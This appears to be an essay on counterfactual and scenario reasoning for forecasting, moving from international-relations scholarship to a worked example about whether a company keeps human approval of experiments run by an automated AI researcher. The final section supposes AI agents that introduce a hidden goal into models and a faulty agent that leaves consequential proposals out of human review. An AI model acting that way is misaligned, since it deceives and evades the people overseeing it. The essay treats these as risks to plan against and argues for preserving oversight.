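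In "Counterfactuals, Past and Future", a chapter in the 1996 book that Tetlock and Belkin edited, the political scientist Steven Weber proposed that scholars use counterfactuals to challenge what they took for granted, including their expectations of the future. In 2000 he, Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems" that their field had been wrong to model itself on physics. Physicists can look for laws because planets keep repeating their orbits, they argued, but politics is more like evolution, where a biologist can explain why a species survived but could not have predicted beforehand that it would. They recommended reasoning forward, by writing several possible stories about the future and checking them against events as they unfold.

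In *Social Science as Case-Based Diagnostics* (Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and colleagues, 2007), the same four scholars complained that fifty years of well-funded research had produced nearly trivial laws, such as that neighbouring states are more likely to fight. Their colleagues seem not to have followed their advice. *International studies in an unpredictable world* (Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues, 2021) found that more and more articles on international relations contain predictions, but only a small, steady share contain predictions about a concrete situation. Even fewer include a narrative or name a period.

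Stein, Barnett and colleagues (1998), in *Five scenarios of the Israel-Palestinian relationship in 2002*, had already tried forward reasoning on a real conflict. Their method has seven steps: identify the driving forces, identify what is already settled, identify what is uncertain, write scenarios with clear plots, find early indicators for each, work out the implications, and list "wild cards" that could upset the scenarios. The 14 scholars had completed only the first four steps when they published. They described 2002 by whether there would be violence, a negotiated agreement, more territory for the Palestinians than in 1997, and a Palestinian state instead of autonomy, which gives 16 combinations. They agreed that every path would involve violence, which left eight, and ruled out three of those as very unlikely, leaving five.

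At first most of the group expected a two-state solution, but they became much less confident after listing what it would require. They were right about the violence. An uprising began in September 2000, and there was no final agreement by 2002. But Israel's army reoccupied most West Bank cities in 2002, and none of the 16 combinations included an outcome in which the Palestinians had less control than in 1997.

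One of the group's paths to two states began with the Labor leader Ehud Barak winning power with a comfortable majority. Barak did win in 1999, but his coalition was falling apart when he met the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat at Camp David in July 2000, and the talks failed before the uprising started. A reader can see which link in the reasoning failed because Stein and colleagues had written the links down. In Sylvan, Keller and Haftel (2004), *Forecasting Israeli-Palestinian Relations*, a member of the group helped turn experts' reasoning about such scenarios into a computer model. Because the model's rules are explicit, researchers can vary an assumption and see whether the forecast changes.

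Critical event analysis is a more formal method for looking backwards, but a planner can use its tests in advance. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney call an event critical if it was both unexpected and causally important for a stated outcome. They imagine the possible histories of a case and ask how necessary and how sufficient the event was for the outcome. A critical event must score well above 50% on one of these and clearly above zero on both. To test a claim of necessity, they look for the smallest change to history that produces the outcome without the event. A tiny change would have produced the AI boom without ChatGPT, but it would have taken a bigger one to give OpenAI its lead.

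García-Montoya and Mahoney also warn that many small, ordinary causes pushing in the same direction can produce a surprising outcome without any critical event. The fall in the cost of AI that DeepSeek made visible looks like such a case.

None of these methods covers the society a new technology enters. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, begin by asking what would have happened if countries had built atomic bombs in the early 1930s. Those countries were in an economic depression and extremist movements were gaining power, so the bomb might have deterred war or made it far worse. They propose writing one set of scenarios for AI and another for society, then "injecting" each future for AI into several future societies. In one of their examples, software that finds links between distant fields of research would help universities that want to work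 across disciplines but do little for those that don't.

Their atomic example changes a lot of history, since physicists discovered the neutron only in 1932. A smaller counterfactual changes just one scientist's reaction. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made new elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken apart, but few people took notice. If Fermi had checked her idea, governments would have known about fission more than four years earlier, when Hitler was in power but the war had not begun.

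### A procedure in five steps

A procedure for AI can combine these ideas:

1. Name the outcome, with a date and a way of checking it.
2. List the decisions still open that could affect it, and who holds each one. Include dull decisions, and people who could reverse someone else's.
3. Change one decision at a time by minimal rewrite, using only options its holder really has.
4. Ask whether the paths would rejoin. Find out who else would soon do the same thing, who could undo it, and what would keep the change in place.
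5. Choose whether to track the decision, prepare for either result or try to influence it.

The last step addresses a criticism of scenario methods. *Comparing Political Futures* argues that scenarios are most useful when they help shape a policy response, and that otherwise the method has often been "something of a cop-out" that blurs prediction with planning.

In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki points out that people can often study a decision's consequences one link at a time, although following all of them becomes impossible in complex systems. Setting a date for the outcome also limits the search, because a planner can then ignore any consequence that will not affect the outcome by that date.

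The planner has to say whether other people's reactions are held fixed. Virmajoki's example is the western front in the First World War, where each side countered the other's offensives and the lines stayed where they were. An extra offensive would have changed little if the defenders could respond, but it might have broken through if their response were held fixed. Both answers are useful as long as they aren't confused.

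Hindsight is harder to guard against. Stein and her colleagues committed themselves to regular reports in a journal so that they could not misremember their analysis four years later, and a company can do the same with a dated file. The list of open decisions can also be biased if its author believes that events had to turn out as they did. Tetlock (2015), *Edge Master Class 2015*, reports that when ordinary people consider how easily they might never have met their partner, they become more convinced that the match was meant to be, whereas superforecasters accept that they could have married someone else. Tetlock recommends what the economist Albert Hirschman called "self-subversion", which means taking seriously the counterfactuals that suit the other side. Someone who does this with OpenAI's success will probably list more open decisions for the company's future.

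### How much uncertainty one decision adds

A planner can judge which decisions deserve attention by estimating how much each one adds to the uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose a decision has two options, p is the chance of one of them, and d is the difference the choice makes to the outcome's probability. If the outcome has a 60% chance under one option and 40% under the other, d is 0.2.

Today's forecast is an average of the two, weighted by p. When the decision comes, the forecast will move by (1 − p)d with probability p, or by pd in the other direction with probability 1 − p. The average of the squared moves is

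p(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

When d is 0.2, the result is 0.01 if p is 0.5 and 0.0019 if p is 0.95, so a nearly settled decision adds about a fifth as much uncertainty as an even one with the same effect. If the paths partly rejoin and d halves by the date of interest, the result falls to a quarter of its value, which at even odds means from 0.01 to 0.0025.

The measure is also the amount by which learning the decision should lower a forecaster's expected Brier score for the outcome. An outcome at 50% has an expected score of 0.25. If a decision is equally likely to go either way, and the outcome's probability is 60% after one choice and 40% after the other, learning the decision lowers that score by only 4%. Single decisions will usually have small values on this measure, much as the best cruxes did in the debate between AI sceptics and worried experts.

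The result also depends on the outcome chosen. In the illustrative figures for ChatGPT's release, the decision to launch scores 36 times as high when the outcome is OpenAI's lead as when it is the arrival of a mass-audience chatbot.

García-Montoya and Mahoney measure contingency differently, by the share of possible histories in which the event does not happen, so freak events score highest. This measure suits a historian explaining a surprise. For a planner, a freak event with the same effect adds little expected uncertainty because it will probably not happen, though the planner may still want insurance against it if the damage would be severe.

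Someone who wants to change the outcome should use a different calculation. If a person can shift p by some amount, the outcome's probability changes by that amount multiplied by d. Their influence therefore depends on d and on how far they can move p, whether or not the decision is close. Suppose a famous bill has a 50% chance of becoming law and d is 0.2. A charity that joins hundreds of lobbyists might move the bill's chances by half a percentage point, which changes the outcome's probability by 0.1 points. Now suppose a little-known standards committee has a 95% chance of adopting a bad draft, and d is also 0.2. If nobody else has written to the committee, a good technical objection might lower that chance to 75%, which changes the outcome's probability by four points. The committee's decision scores about a fifth as high as the bill on the uncertainty measure, but effort spent there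 changes the outcome's probability forty times as much.

### Who approves an automated researcher's experiments?

OpenAI's stated goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Suppose it or another company succeeds, and its AI agents can now propose experiments, run them and use the results to improve the next model. The company has to decide whether people must still approve experiments before they run. All the figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the procedure works.

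The outcome needs a date and a test. For example, it could be that by the end of 2029 the company discovers a serious fault in one of its models, such as a hidden goal, that its automated researchers introduced and people missed for at least three months.

The company's leaders decide whether to keep requiring approval. Research managers decide which proposals go to reviewers and how much time reviewers get for each. Rivals decide whether to drop approval themselves, and officials decide whether to check models that companies use only internally.

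The managers' decision matters because of the workload. If the agents make 10,000 proposals a week and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the company needs 2,500 hours of reviewing, or about 63 full-time reviewers. With six reviewers, each proposal gets less than a minute and a half. If managers send people only the most consequential 5%, about three reviewers can review them all carefully. But somebody has to pick that 5%, and if the agents do it, a faulty agent may leave out a consequential one.

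Now assume these chances of the fault:

| Approval of experiments | Chance of the fault by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 35% |
| Kept, but reviewers rush | 30% |
| Kept, and reviewers have enough time | 10% |

We also assume a 60% chance that the leaders keep approval and a 25% chance that the managers have set up proper review. If the leaders keep approval, the average chance of the fault is 25% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30%). If they drop it, the chance is 35%, so d for their decision is 0.10. The managers' choice changes the risk by 20 percentage points if the leaders keep approval and has no effect if they drop it, so d for the managers' choice is 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.12.

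| Decision | p | d | p(1 − p)d² | Assumed shift in p from a determined effort | Fall in the chance of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders keep approval | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0024 | 10 points | 1 point |
| Managers give reviewers enough time | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.0027 | 50 points | 6 points |

The two decisions add about the same amount of uncertainty, but the managers' decision is a much better one to try to influence. A safety team could hire and train reviewers in 2027, before anyone is in a hurry, whereas the leaders will choose under pressure from investors and rivals. Influencing both decisions would lower the chance of the fault by eight points, one more than the sum of the separate effects, because proper review helps more when the leaders are likelier to keep approval. So planners should not simply add up scores for decisions that depend on one another.

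Whether the paths rejoin depends on what happens after the choice. If the leaders drop approval and restore it a few months later, the difference might halve, and their decision's score would fall from 0.0024 to 0.0006. Restoring it may be hard, though, once the reviewers have left and the company has scheduled its work around experiments that start immediately. The paths can also rejoin if the leaders keep careful approval but growing numbers of proposals gradually turn it into a formality.

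Rivals' reactions matter most for a different outcome, whether the company has the best model at the end of 2028. Suppose each experiment runs for two days and depends on the one before. Waiting a day for approval each time makes the sequence take 50% longer. If rivals do nothing, dropping approval might raise the company's chance of leading from 45% to 60%, for a score of 0.0054. If rivals drop approval as well, the chance might rise only to 47%, for a score of about 0.0001. A leader who considers only the first case will expect dropping approval to add 15 points, but most of that gain would disappear once rivals followed, and every company would be taking more risk.

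The leaders' choice also depends on their circumstances. If the same automated researcher were placed in a world where the nearest rival is two months behind, the chance that the leaders keep approval might fall to 40%, while a year's lead might raise it to 80%. On these figures, the chance of the fault would be 31% in the close race and 27% with the long lead. The difference is small because the reviewers would probably be rushing in both worlds.

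Outsiders are unlikely to see the decision, since a company can drop approval quietly, just as OpenAI's directors voted. They can track how much research agents complete without help to tell whether the choice is getting closer, but not which way it will go. To prepare for either choice, regulators could require that every experiment be logged in a record the agents cannot alter, and customers could keep a second supplier ready. Staff and directors are in the best position to influence the decision.

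Publishing the forecast may change it. *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?* lists self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions among the usual explanations for slow progress in the study of people. If a newspaper reported a 40% chance that the company would drop approval, the leaders might keep it out of embarrassment, or rivals might drop theirs to avoid falling behind. Publicity would mainly change p and affect d less, because d is conditional on the choice. A forecaster who wants to warn people without setting off a race could therefore publish d and record p privately in a dated file. A forecaster who wants the company to keep approval will be glad if a warning proves wrong because people acted on it.

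The ranking of the two decisions depends heavily on the assumption that rushed reviewers catch very little. If rushed review lowered the chance of the fault to 15% instead of 30%, the leaders' decision would score 0.011 and the managers' 0.0002. Persuading the leaders would then also do more good than hiring reviewers. A company could test the assumption now, without waiting until 2028, by hiding faulty proposals among real ones, giving some reviewers 90 seconds for each and others 15 minutes, and counting how many faults each group finds.
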